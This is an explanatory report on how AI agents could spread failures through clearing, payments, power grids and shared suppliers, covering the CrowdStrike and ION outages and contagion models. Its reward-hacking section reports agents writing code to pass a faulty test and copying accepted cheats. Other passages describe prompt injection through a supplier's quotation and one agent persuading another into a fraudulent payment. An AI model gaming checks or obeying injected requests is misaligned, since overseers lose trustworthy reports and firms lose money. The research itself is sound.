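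The CME halt began on Thanksgiving evening, when most of Wall Street was closed, which limited the damage. It still affected firms that used CME only for data. Some currency dealers base their prices on CME's futures, and *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems* reports that at least one had to withdraw its quotes. That was a safe response, whereas an AI agent that treated the last price it had received as current would have kept trading at prices that might have been hours old.

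### An update that reached everyone at once

A supplier that sends the same faulty file to every site can disable the backups along with the main systems. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty file that its software on Windows computers used to detect suspicious activity. More than 8 million machines began to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

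CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the error. The file used a type of rule with 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software had never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value there, so the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The program that checked new files missed the problem because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

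CrowdStrike had released four earlier rules of this type without trouble and partly relied on that record when it approved the new ones. But none of the earlier rules had used the faulty part of the software, so their success was not evidence that the new ones would work. A firm that judges an AI agent by its past performance can likewise miss faults that the agent's earlier tasks never exposed.

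CrowdStrike's software includes AI models, but the faulty file was not part of them. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected Windows computers that had been switched off or disconnected, and Mac and Linux machines were never at risk. But it took ten days for the number of Windows machines online to return to about 99% of its usual level. Customers could run an older version of the software itself so that others might find any faults first, but they could not delay these files. CrowdStrike has since given them that control and begun to release the files in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to 1% of the machines first and waited for the results, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million.

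Slower updates leave systems exposed for longer when the update fixes a security flaw, and AI is now finding many more such flaws. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), cites Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, whereas a year earlier AI models were finding them in single or double digits. Suppliers then have to fix their software quickly, and rushed fixes can themselves cause outages.

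### Why attackers prefer shared components

In January 2023 criminals attacked ION Cleared Derivatives, whose software helps banks and brokers place and process trades in cleared derivatives. LockBit, a Russian-linked ransomware group that locks victims' files until they pay, claimed responsibility. A-Team Insight reported that the attack affected 42 customers and forced several to process trades by hand.

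ION said that the attack had reached only one part of its systems and that it had disconnected all the affected servers (Mondo Visione, *ION Cleared Derivatives Cyber Event*, 2023). This contained the attack but also left customers without the service. The attack began on 31 January, and two days later it was still affecting some clearing members' reports to the US derivatives regulator (CFTC, 2023). Recovery from an attack can take longer than recovery from an accident because the supplier must make sure the intruders have gone before it reconnects anyone. That makes customers' ability to work by hand more important, and they may lose it if agents do the work for years.

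A criminal who attacks a shared supplier gets more victims for the money. Suppose breaking into one broker costs $200,000, so breaking into 42 separately would cost $8.4 million. If breaking into their common supplier costs ten times as much as breaking into one broker, the attack costs $2 million, or about $48,000 per victim. The supplier is also under more pressure to pay a ransom, because dozens of customers are waiting for it to recover. Its software may already have access to their systems, which would save the attacker from having to break into each one.

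A shared AI model also attracts attackers because they can usually buy access to it and practise. Even if a hidden instruction in a supplier's quotation hijacks the model only once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker can test thousands of wordings in private and send out only one that works nearly every time. Firms' own instructions and permissions would stop some of these attacks, but the attacker would not have to start again for each target. Americans for Responsible Innovation also warns that someone could tamper with a model's training data or software supply chain, which would introduce the weakness before any customer installed the model.

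A large supplier can also defend itself better than its customers can. DTCC argues in its filing that its cloud provider can withstand far larger floods of hostile traffic than DTCC's own data centres can. Sharing a supplier probably reduces the risk from such attacks. It helps less against an intruder who gets inside, because protection then depends on the supplier keeping its customers' systems separate from one another.

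AI could also make attacks on shared suppliers faster and cheaper. In a letter to the G20's finance ministers in August 2026, Andrew Bailey, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, warned that the most immediate concern about advanced AI was its possible effect on cyber risk. He urged financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack, and stressed the importance of resilience at the technology companies many of them depend on (Financial Stability Board, 2026).

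AI can make familiar attacks more dangerous just by speeding them up. Suppose a shared supplier takes 10 days to repair each serious flaw after it becomes public, and attackers need 20 days to learn how to exploit it. The repair always arrives in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, every flaw leaves all the supplier's customers exposed for five days. The supplier could close the gap by sending repairs to everyone on the first day, but it would then have no time to try them on a few machines first. CrowdStrike's faulty file reached 8 million computers because it was sent out without such a trial.

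## How does a fault spread from one participant or sector to the next?

In contagion, a fault travels from one participant to the next, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file reached every affected computer directly from the supplier. Whether a contagious fault dies out or spreads through the whole system depends mainly on how many further failures each failure causes.

### The threshold for a large outbreak

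Suppose each agent has c links to other agents on average, and a fault crosses each link with probability q. The branching ratio, the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes, is

b = c × q

If c is 10 and q is 0.09, the branching ratio is 0.9. The first faulty agent passes the fault to 0.9 others on average, those pass it to 0.81, and so on. The expected total, including the first agent, is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 agents, or one in a thousand in a system of 10,000.

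If q is 0.2, the branching ratio is 2, and the number of new failures doubles at each step until the fault starts to meet agents it has already reached. Nagaraj and Lee take the final size from the mathematics of epidemics. Suppose a large outbreak reaches a share S of the agents. An agent then has on average b × S links that would bring it the fault, and the chance that it has none is exp(−bS). The agents with none are the ones that escape, so

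S = 1 − exp(−bS)

For b = 2, S is about 0.80. S is also the chance that one fault starts a large outbreak, so about one fault in five dies out after reaching a few agents.

| Chance of crossing a link (q) | Branching ratio, with 10 links | Share reached in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.9 | No large outbreak |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 18% |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 80% |
| 0.30 | 3.0 | 94% |

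The first two rows differ by two percentage points in q, a gap that a firm would need several thousand tests to detect reliably. Yet the system contains its faults in one row and can lose almost a fifth of its agents in the other.

Segmentation limits the damage above the threshold. If an operator divides the agents into four equal, isolated segments, an outbreak that starts in one can reach 80% of that segment, or 20% of the system. Nagaraj and Lee's simulation with 4,000 agents closely matched this result. The calculation assumes that every agent still has ten links, all inside its own segment. If the operator only cut the links between segments, each agent would keep about 2.5 of its ten links, the branching ratio would fall to 0.5, and no large outbreak could occur. The 20% cap also applies only to a fault that starts in one place. An attacker who starts in all four segments at once still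 reaches 80% of the system.

### Where the simple formula misdescribes clearing and grids

The formula assumes that links are scattered at random, so that most agents have a similar number. In clearing, a CCP has a link to every member, while a small broker may deal with only a few firms. Newman, in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, derived a threshold for any distribution of links. A large outbreak becomes possible when q exceeds

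average of k / average of k(k − 1)

where k is a participant's number of links. For random links with an average of 10, this gives the familiar 10%. Now suppose that 95% of participants have 5 links and the other 5% have 105. The average is still 10, but the threshold falls to 10 / 565, or about 1.8%. A fault that crosses 9% of links would die out in the random network and spread widely in this one. The reason is that a fault travelling along a link is more likely to arrive at a hub, because more links lead there, and a hub then has many ways to pass it on.

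Hubs also make the average outbreak a poor guide to how far any one fault will spread. *Mapping systemic risk* (2014), a study of lending between banks, found that when a few banks have very many links, the number of failures is similarly lopsided, with most single shocks causing few failures and a small number causing very many.

Newman's formula treats a hub as no harder to infect than any other participant, which is wrong for a central counterparty (CCP). Margin and the default fund are meant to stop a member's failure from reaching the CCP, so the chance of it spreading that way (q) might be one in 10,000. But if the CCP itself failed, it would hurt almost every member, so q is close to one in that direction. Averaging the two values would give the wrong risk for both directions. The CCP's ability to withstand a member's failure matters far more than the number of links in the market.

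Power grids also have hubs, but they are modest. In *Comparing the Topological and Electrical Structure*, Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and colleagues (2011) examined a model of the eastern North American grid with 41,228 nodes and an average of 2.5 links per node. The best-connected node had 29 links, compared with 12 in a random network of the same size and 419 in a network grown so that new nodes favour well-connected ones.

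A fault in a power grid can spread directly to a distant line. When a line fails, its current moves at once to every parallel path, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, note that this happened repeatedly in a 1996 blackout in the western United States.

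The chance that a fault spreads also depends on the time of day. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts. At night each carries 45, so if one fails, the other takes 90 and stays within its limit. In the evening each carries 60, so the other would have to take 120. The fault's q is therefore zero at night and close to one in the evening, so an operator can't rely on a single measurement of the branching ratio.

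### Links that absorb losses and links that spread them

Links between banks or grids can spread a fault, but they can also share a burden. Economists disagreed for years about which effect was stronger. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) showed that this depends on the size of the shock.

In one model, banks lend to one another and invest in projects. Each bank must pay outsiders with a prior claim, such as depositors, staff and the tax authority, before it repays other banks. If a bank's project earns too little, the bank has to sell it early at a loss, and if the proceeds don't cover its debts, it defaults on the banks that lent to it.

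In a simplified example, ten banks each have $10 million to spare, and one fails to repay $45 million. If it borrowed equally from the other nine, each loses $5 million and survives. If the banks instead form a ring, each borrowing from only one other, a single creditor loses the whole $45 million. It covers $10 million, fails, and passes on a $35 million shortfall to its own creditor, which passes on $25 million. In total, four creditors fail before a fifth absorbs the last $5 million.

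If the missing sum is $180 million, each of the nine other banks in the fully connected network loses $20 million, and all nine fail because together they have only $90 million to spare. If the ten banks had formed two groups of five with no loans between the groups, the four other banks in the affected group would fail and the second group would lose nothing. Outsiders such as depositors would bear the rest of the loss, so the separation protects the banking system but not necessarily the public.

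The 2020 survey *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* describes highly connected financial networks as "robust yet fragile". A default fund has the same property. In 2018, Nasdaq Clearing's fund spread a €107 million loss thinly enough for its members to absorb, but a loss larger than their spare resources would reach all of them through the same fund. An AI protocol that let every firm deal easily with every other would probably make a market more connected, with fewer small failures but greater exposure to large ones.

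The result depends on debt, which a borrower pays in full until it suddenly cannot. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast it with earlier work on production, in which a shock passes smoothly from one industry to its customers. In that work, the risk of a deep downturn depended on how unequally connected the industries were, and the density of links made no difference. For the kettle factory, one thermostat maker that supplies the whole industry would then be a bigger worry than a long list of suppliers.

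Connections between power grids can also either limit or spread failures. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) describes a model based on real power grids in which adding some connections between two networks cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the other could take some of the extra load. Beyond a certain point, more connections did harm because overloads could also spread from the other network.

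### Two networks that need each other

A power grid needs communications to control it, and communications equipment needs power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, an influential 2010 paper by Buldyrev and colleagues, models such mutual dependence by pairing each node in one network with a node in the other. A node works only if its partner works and it remains connected to the main body of its own network.

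If some power stations fail at random, their partner servers stop. Other servers that were connected only through those servers are cut off and stop too, which shuts down their partner power stations. This continues until the failures stop spreading or every station and server has failed.

*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (2010), compares a single network with two networks that fully depend on each other. If nodes have k random links on average, the single network falls apart when only 1/k of its nodes survive, while the pair falls apart when 2.4554/k survive. With four links per node, the single network can lose 75% of its nodes before it falls apart, but the pair can lose only 39%.

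The pair of networks also collapses differently from a single network, which shrinks gradually as it loses nodes. Near the threshold, the pair goes through many small rounds of failure in which its size hardly changes, then suddenly collapses completely. Operators watching the small rounds could easily conclude that the worst was over.

Hubs protect a single network against random failures, but in this model they make a pair of interdependent networks weaker, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network. If only a small share of the nodes depend on the other network, for instance because most servers have emergency power, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline again.

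#### Did this happen in Italy?

The 2010 paper cited Italy's blackout of 28 September 2003 as a real case in which power station failures shut down internet nodes, and the loss of those nodes shut down more power stations. UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, gave a different account in its official investigation, the *Final Report of the Investigation Committee* (2004). At 03:01, a Swiss line carrying power towards Italy flashed over to a tree. Its load moved to a second Swiss line, which could bear the overload for about 15 minutes. Operators did not know of this limit, and ten minutes passed before the Swiss control centre phoned Rome to ask for a cut in imports. The cut was too small, and at 03:25 the second line also flashed over to a tree.

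The remaining lines to Italy disconnected about 12 seconds later. During those seconds, low voltage tripped several Italian power stations, and more tripped after the separation. The frequency fell until the grid collapsed two and a half minutes after Italy was cut off. None of the four main causes UCTE lists is a failure of the communications network.

Korkali and colleagues object to the model more generally. Grid operators mostly use their own control networks, not the public internet, and nearly all the equipment has backup batteries. When a control link fails, operators lose sight of the power station, but it keeps running under its local controls. In Italy, communication failures hampered the recovery, which made the blackout longer rather than wider.

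To see how much this matters, Korkali and colleagues simulated grids the size of Poland's, with 2,383 nodes, and gave a control centre power to reduce supply or demand at any node it could still reach. They then varied what happened when power or communications failed:

- If a lost control link immediately disconnected the local generators and customers, more links between the two networks made the grid more fragile.
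- If batteries kept all the communications running, more links made the grid steadily more robust.
- If a control node's chance of failing rose with the share of local demand lost, so that a 50% loss gave a 50% chance, more links still helped, though less.

This is a simulation, but its assumptions are closer to engineering practice than Buldyrev's. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) modelled Italy's actual network and found it robust against total failure, although parts of it were very vulnerable. The same distinction applies to the agent that schedules home batteries. The connection is mostly a benefit if a battery that loses contact with the agent continues on a safe local setting, but if the battery switches off instead, every communications fault becomes a power fault.

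### Agents can persuade one another

A conventional fault needs a technical route to spread, such as a shared password or a corrupted file, but a compromised AI agent can also spread harm by asking another agent to act. For example, an attacker who controls a distributor's agent can use it to tell a kettle factory's agent that head office has already approved a rush payment. If the factory's agent accepts the message, it makes the payment using its own valid permissions, even though it is working normally.

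Nagaraj and Lee treat persuasion as a second set of links, alongside the technical ones, and add the two branching ratios. Suppose technical faults have a branching ratio of 0.8, below the threshold of 1. Each agent can also write to 20 others, which accept a harmful request 2% of the time, and this adds 0.4. The total is 1.2, and a large outbreak would reach 31% of the agents, although a security team that tested only the technical links would have approved the system.

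Adding the two branching ratios assumes that an agent persuaded to act also passes on the technical fault. If it can pass on only the request, the larger ratio has to exceed 1 by itself, and this system would stay below the threshold. But if agents accepted 10% of harmful requests, persuasion alone would have a branching ratio of 2 and could reach 80% of the system, no matter how many firewalls divided it. Nagaraj and Lee suspect, but have not measured, that a false pretext would also work across different models more often than a technical exploit does, because it targets the task rather than the software.

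#### An experiment on cheating

Experiments now provide evidence that bad behaviour can spread between agents without any attacker. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. They were told not to write code to suit the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent deliberately wrote code that produced the wrong answer.

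In one study, 7% of AI agents cheated on coding tasks when they worked alone. Other agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' code, where an automatic check marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. The record may have made cheating seem permitted and also shown agents a method that worked. A clearing member could have the same problem if it blocks an improper payment but leaves it in a log that other agents read.

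After an honest agent warned the team about the cheat, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the rest, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached 12% when they posted warnings.

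Imitation explains only part of this. The planted cheater's six neighbours were at most about 3% of the 191 ordinary agents in a network, so most of the 11% who cheated in the first round after its cheat had not seen it. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty, which suggests that seeing honest failures may also lead agents to cheat. The 44% therefore doesn't isolate how easily a cheat spreads across one link, and multiplying it by six would not give a reliable branching ratio.

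The spread also had limits, since all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. In a different experiment, agents moved to a new problem within the same conversation. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. Long-running agents may therefore be more likely to carry bad behavior from one task to the next than agents that start each task afresh.

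Models responded very differently to seeing an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases, while one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%. The network experiments used a single OpenAI model, so they do not show how cheating would spread through a market that uses different models.

All the tasks were programming problems with no honest way to pass. A purchasing agent can usually do its job honestly, so it would probably cheat less often. But if no approved supplier can meet its delivery target, it is in much the same position. If it then skips a safety check and the ordering system marks the purchase as complete, other agents that consult the purchase history will see that skipping the check works.

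### Deference that rises under stress

Agents can also fail together by relying too much on one another's judgement. Nagaraj and Lee describe this with a number d, the share of its peers' average loss that each agent adds to its own by following them. If each agent's own mistakes cost m on average, the average loss L satisfies

L = m + d × L, so L = m / (1 − d)

If d is 0.5, following others doubles the average loss. With many agents and a constant d, though, individual mistakes still average out, so the average loss is higher but no month is unusually bad.

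This changes if agents defer more when conditions are bad. Suppose m is $1,000 and d is 0.1 in calm months, so the average loss is about $1,111. In the 3% of months with severe market stress, agents trust their own information less and d rises to 0.6, which raises the average loss to $2,500. The mean over all months is about $1,153, but the average in the worst 5% of months, the expected shortfall, is about $1,944. This would happen even if every agent ran on a different model with different data and tools.

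Using more diverse models does not reduce this risk, because it comes only from the stressful conditions the agents share and their tendency to take cues from one another. Dividing the agents into groups that do not communicate reduces the risk gradually as the number of groups grows. In this example, the worst months cost about $790 more than the mean with one group, about $150 more with 16 groups and about $70 more with 64. Even this reduction requires the groups to face stress at different times, which is unlikely when a whole market is falling.

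The mathematics holds, but it rests on the assumption that AI agents defer more under stress, which Nagaraj and Lee say no experiment has tested. They cite a study in which Hansen and Lee repeated a classic experiment on herding in financial markets, using language models in place of professionals. The models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people, and fell into chains of imitation less often. These results are reassuring about calm conditions, but models instructed to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, so deference depends partly on the operator's instructions. Repeating the experiment with tight deadlines or contradictory information would show whether d rises under stress.

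### A loop through four sectors

Faults can also cross between sectors. *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks* (2018) lists some of the main dependencies: the internet needs electricity, transport needs fuel and electricity, and the controls of gas and water systems need telecommunications. Such dependencies can form a loop. In the following scenario, a regional blackout leads to a fuel shortage that prolongs the blackout.

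| Step | How the failure could pass | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to data centres | The blackout stops the computers that run firms' agents | Batteries, diesel generators, a data centre in another region |
| Data centres to clearing | Members cannot send margin payments | A backup site, payment by hand, margin the CCP already holds |
| Clearing to suppliers | Members in difficulty hold back cash and credit from a fuel distributor | The distributor's own cash, other lenders, suppliers willing to wait for payment |
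| Suppliers to power | Fuel and spare parts do not reach power stations and repair crews | Stocks on site, other distributors, help from neighbouring utilities |

The later steps are slow, because a fuel distributor without credit might keep delivering for days. If the data centres have fuel for two days and the power returns after one, the loop stops at its first step. If the blackout lasts three days, the generators run out of fuel on the third, unless the distributor, now short of cash, delivers more. Data centres can also harm the grid more directly by disconnecting from it in large numbers at once.

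Suppose the protection fails 10% of the time at the first step, 20% at the second and 10% at each of the last two. The chance that one blackout goes all the way round is then

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002

or one in 5,000. These percentages are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the protections fail independently. A long winter storm could block the roads, drain the generators and keep staff at home at the same time. If each protection then failed half the time, the chance would be one in 16.

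AI agents could weaken several protections at once if clearing members and a fuel distributor ran them in the same cloud region and their staff no longer knew how to do the work by hand. An agent could also help, for example by finding another distributor within minutes, if it runs somewhere that still has power.

### A long outage or a lasting collapse?

Even a fault that spread through all three sectors would most likely cause a long outage rather than a lasting collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes severe but recoverable disruption from the permanent loss of the ability to recover. Evidence for severe disruption does not establish permanent loss, which would also require every realistic means of repair to fail.

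Italy's blackout covered almost the whole country, but it was short. Power returned to nearly all of the north before 08:00, to the centre at about noon, to the rest of the mainland at 17:00 and to Sicily at 21:40. The equipment was largely intact, and crews could reconnect it piece by piece. Repairing physical damage takes longer. If a fault destroyed five large transformers and factories could replace one a month, some districts might wait five months, but the outage would still end. It would become a lasting collapse only if the factories could not work either, for lack of power, parts or pay, and nobody outside the region could supply replacements.

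Mutual dependence between sectors is more dangerous during the recovery than during the first few minutes of a failure. Most power stations need electricity to start. UCTE found that Italy might have recovered sooner if more stations had kept running on their own supply after the grid collapsed, or had been able to start without outside power. A utility whose scheduling agents run in a data centre that has also lost power would face a further obstacle, unless its staff can restart the grid without the agents.

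## How could AI agents strain clearing and payments?

A clearing house can drain cash from its members even when every computer and AI agent is working properly. The cause is a correlated response, in which members all receive larger margin calls on the same morning and raise the money in the same few ways.

### How a margin call can feed on itself

When prices jump, the CCP's model raises its estimate of volatility (how widely prices swing), and the CCP calls for more collateral, known as margin. Members without spare cash sell assets or hold back payments they owe to others. Their sales move prices again, which raises the estimate further. Economists call a rule procyclical if it requires the most when market conditions are worst, and margin is a standard example.

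A common way to estimate volatility is to update the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, every day:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (today's price change)²

If the price moves by five standard deviations in a day, the squared change is 25 times the old variance. The new variance is therefore 0.94 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44 times the old one. Volatility is the square root of variance, so it rises by about 56%, and margin proportional to volatility rises by the same percentage overnight.

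Dealer A, who bought 100 units at $50, had posted $600 in initial margin to cover all but the worst 1% of two-day price falls. If price changes follow a normal distribution, this implies a daily standard deviation of about $1.82 a unit. After a five-standard-deviation fall of about $9.12, Dealer A must pay $912 in variation margin for its loss and $337 in extra initial margin. Dealer B, on the other side of the trade, receives the $912 but must post another $337. The rise in initial margin therefore takes cash from both dealers, unlike variation margin, which only moves cash from the loser to the winner.

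Suppose members' sales push the price down the next day by another three of the original standard deviations. Initial margin rises again, to 68% above its starting level, and Dealer A must provide another $620, mostly to cover its new loss. The spiral dies out if each round of selling moves the price less than the round before. But margin falls slowly. Even without the second price drop, it would still be about 31% above its starting level after eleven ordinary days.

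### Floors, buffers and a disputed measure

CCPs soften the jump by collecting more margin in calm periods than the model requires. A buffer adds a percentage to the model's figure, which the CCP lets shrink when that figure rises. A floor stops margin from falling below the level justified by a long price history that includes past crises. A stress weight means that part of the margin is always based on what a crisis would require. The table applies an illustrative version of each to Dealer A's $600.

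| Method | Margin in calm times | Margin after the jump | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 | $937 | 56% |
| 25% buffer | $750 | $937 | 25% |
| Floor of $800 | $800 | $937 | 17% |
| 25% weight on a crisis margin of $1,200 | $750 | $1,003 | 34% |

For this protection, Dealer A must keep an extra $150 to $200 tied up on ordinary days. None of the methods reduces the $912 of variation margin, which is the larger part of what it owes.

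Members also need to know how sharply each CCP's margin responds to market risk. In May 2026, CPMI and IOSCO, two international bodies that set standards for clearing houses, proposed a common measure. Each CCP would publish the largest rise in initial margin on its most relevant products over one and 20 business days, alongside the change in market risk (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). If margin rose by 56% while risk rose by 40%, members could see that the model had raised margin more than the risk warranted. CCPs would also offer simulators that let members calculate the margin on a hypothetical portfolio in a crisis.

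Some clearing houses want the standard-setters to drop the proposed measure. Their association, CCP Global, explains why in *CPMI-IOSCO Consultation on Updated Guidance and Public Disclosures* (2026). Many clearing houses set margin on a member's whole portfolio, not on each product. If a member has bought one contract and sold a similar one, the margin on each might rise by 56% while the member's margin call hardly changes. A member that moves from a balanced to a one-sided portfolio could face a far larger increase than the published figure. These clearing houses also argue that nobody has tested the measure across different markets, that it duplicates existing rules, and that a figure from a calm period could lead members to set aside too little cash.

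The measure cannot forecast one member's margin call, as the portfolio objection holds, but the simulators could. The measure would still help members and regulators compare how two CCPs' models treat similar products. The warning about calm periods is harder to answer because the longest observation period is 12 months. The figures would leave out a crisis that ended two years earlier, and an agent that treated them as a forecast would be unprepared for the next crisis.

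### What AI could change in this loop

AI agents could make clearing members sell faster. Suppose forty members each need to sell $15 million of bonds, and buyers can absorb $100 million an hour without much effect on the price. Buyers could absorb the full $600 million if the members' staff spread the sales over six hours, but not if AI agents sold all the bonds within ten minutes.

Similar forecasts could bring the selling forward. With a margin formula as simple as the one above, an agent can calculate tomorrow's call as soon as the price moves. It can also predict that other members will need to sell and that it will get a better price by selling first. The formula helps members prepare for margin calls, but it may also lead their agents to compete to sell before the CCP has called for anything.

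Members would face a different problem if they couldn't predict their margin calls. Cruz Lopez, in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in financial market infrastructures*, lists margin setting among the applications of AI in clearing and payments, and makes explainability one of four principles for using AI. If a neural network with hundreds of inputs replaced the formula, Dealer A's treasurer could no longer calculate the $337 in advance. A simulator would help only with the scenarios someone thought to try. Members would probably keep more cash in reserve, leaving less available to others.

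### When every bank waits to be paid

Holding back payments can do as much harm as selling assets. Banks send one another large sums through real-time gross settlement systems, which settle each payment individually and immediately. A bank needs cash to make these payments, and if it borrows from the central bank, it has to pledge collateral. It is cheaper to wait for incoming payments and use that money to make its own.

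Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $10 million, B owes C the same amount, and C owes A the same amount. If A pays first, B and C can each use the same $10 million to pay their own debts, and the money returns to A. If each bank waits to be paid first, none of the $30 million owed is paid. Liquidity hoarding is when banks wait like this even though they could pay, because they prefer to keep their cash.

Conventional computer models show how sensitive the balance is. *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (Galbiati and Soramäki, 2007) simulates banks that weigh the cost of credit against the cost of delay. The banks' demand for credit follows an S-shaped curve as the ratio of these costs changes, so in the middle of the range a small change in the ratio can shift demand a great deal. An operational incident also makes the simulated banks want more cash.

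The same incident does more harm in a crisis. Danielsson (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of London School of Economics lecture slides, that participants in a stressed market mistake operational failures for insolvency. Other banks would normally blame a late payment on a faulty agent, but in a crisis they might conclude that the sender had run out of money and stop paying it.

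### One AI agent as a bank's cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested whether a language model could manage a bank's payments during the day. They gave OpenAI's o3 model, which had no special training in payments, three tasks and ran each one ten times. For each task, they told the model to act as a cash manager, described a situation and asked for a brief decision.

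| Task | Situation | Usual choice | Runs with that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, an urgent $10 payment possible in the next period | Delay both payments | 10 |
| Priorities | $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, 90% chance of receiving $2 now, 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send the $1, hold the $2 | 9 |
| Funding | Cash costs 1.5% in advance, $5 due now, 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment next, 99% chance of receiving $5 in each period | Obtain $5 | 8 |

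In the caution task, the agent delayed both small payments in all ten runs, even when Aldasoro and Desai cut the chance of the urgent payment to 0.5%. It chose to delay $2 for certain rather than take a 0.5% chance of delaying $10. This makes sense only if delaying a dollar of the urgent payment costs at least 40 times as much as delaying a dollar of the others, but the instructions did not mention any costs.

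Aldasoro and Desai describe the choice to send $1 in the priorities task as not fully optimal. It leaves $9, which is too little for the urgent payment unless the expected $2 arrives. Sending the $2 payment instead would have carried the same 10% risk of falling short and settled twice as much.

The $5 in the funding task was a sensible amount, but the agent's published reasoning understated the risk. The agent put the chance of having to borrow at 0.045%, based on the case where both incoming payments fail. The bank would be short if the urgent payment came and even one incoming payment failed, and the chance of that is about 1.8%.

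In a further test, an agent independently filled in an online questionnaire about similar situations. It tended to ask for a human to intervene when something looked suspicious, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million.

Aldasoro and Desai conclude that banks could automate routine cash management with a person in the loop. In the July 2026 journal version, they more modestly ask whether AI models can "assist" with these tasks. The agent was tested on a few short scenarios, which are weak evidence for any stronger claim, and it accounted for only its own bank's costs.

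The experiment also had only one agent, so it could not show what happens when many banks each use an agent. Suppose Bank A's agent faces the situation in the caution task and delays its payments. One of those payments may be the income that Bank B's agent, facing the situation in the funding task, regards as 99% certain. Both agents have made defensible choices, but Bank B is now short of cash and may delay its own payments to Bank C. Desai has since worked on this question with Danisman and other colleagues in *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (2026).

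### Runs among AI agents

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) tested groups of AI agents that shared a financial system and had not been told to cause trouble. In one test, fifteen AI depositors decided over twelve rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed, but it had to sell assets at a discount to pay those who left. It failed in 77% of runs across seven models. In a similar test, eight lenders decided whether to renew a borrower's loans, and the borrower defaulted in 83% of runs.

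These rates show that, without help, capable models fail to coordinate to prevent a run. The study had no human group, so it can't show whether AI agents are more likely to run than people. Fu and colleagues also chose conditions in which the agents' decisions would determine the outcome, and the agents could neither talk to one another nor see individual withdrawals.

When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before withdrawing, the failure rate fell from 77% to 26%. These binding promises worked best when many agents made them early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. Payment systems have a rough equivalent in throughput guidelines, which set the share of payments that banks should send by a certain time. However, in the simulation by Galbiati and Soramäki, effective guidelines increased the banks' demand for cash.

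### Do AI traders herd more than people?

Investors herd when they ignore their own information and copy others. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, found that four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon herded less than 32 finance professionals did. Each trader received a private hint about an asset's value and could see the earlier trades.

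In an information cascade, traders act on others' trades instead of their own hints. The models did this in 0% to 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and even then they traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

However, the models made very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad. A margin agent could fail similarly if a CCP's screen used colours or labels in an unfamiliar way.

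Later tests have produced conflicting results on whether agents herd. In a simulated stock market, *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents told to favour the majority did not reliably follow it. But Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found strong herding in 13 models. Their agents chose from 48 unfamiliar songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some could see how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

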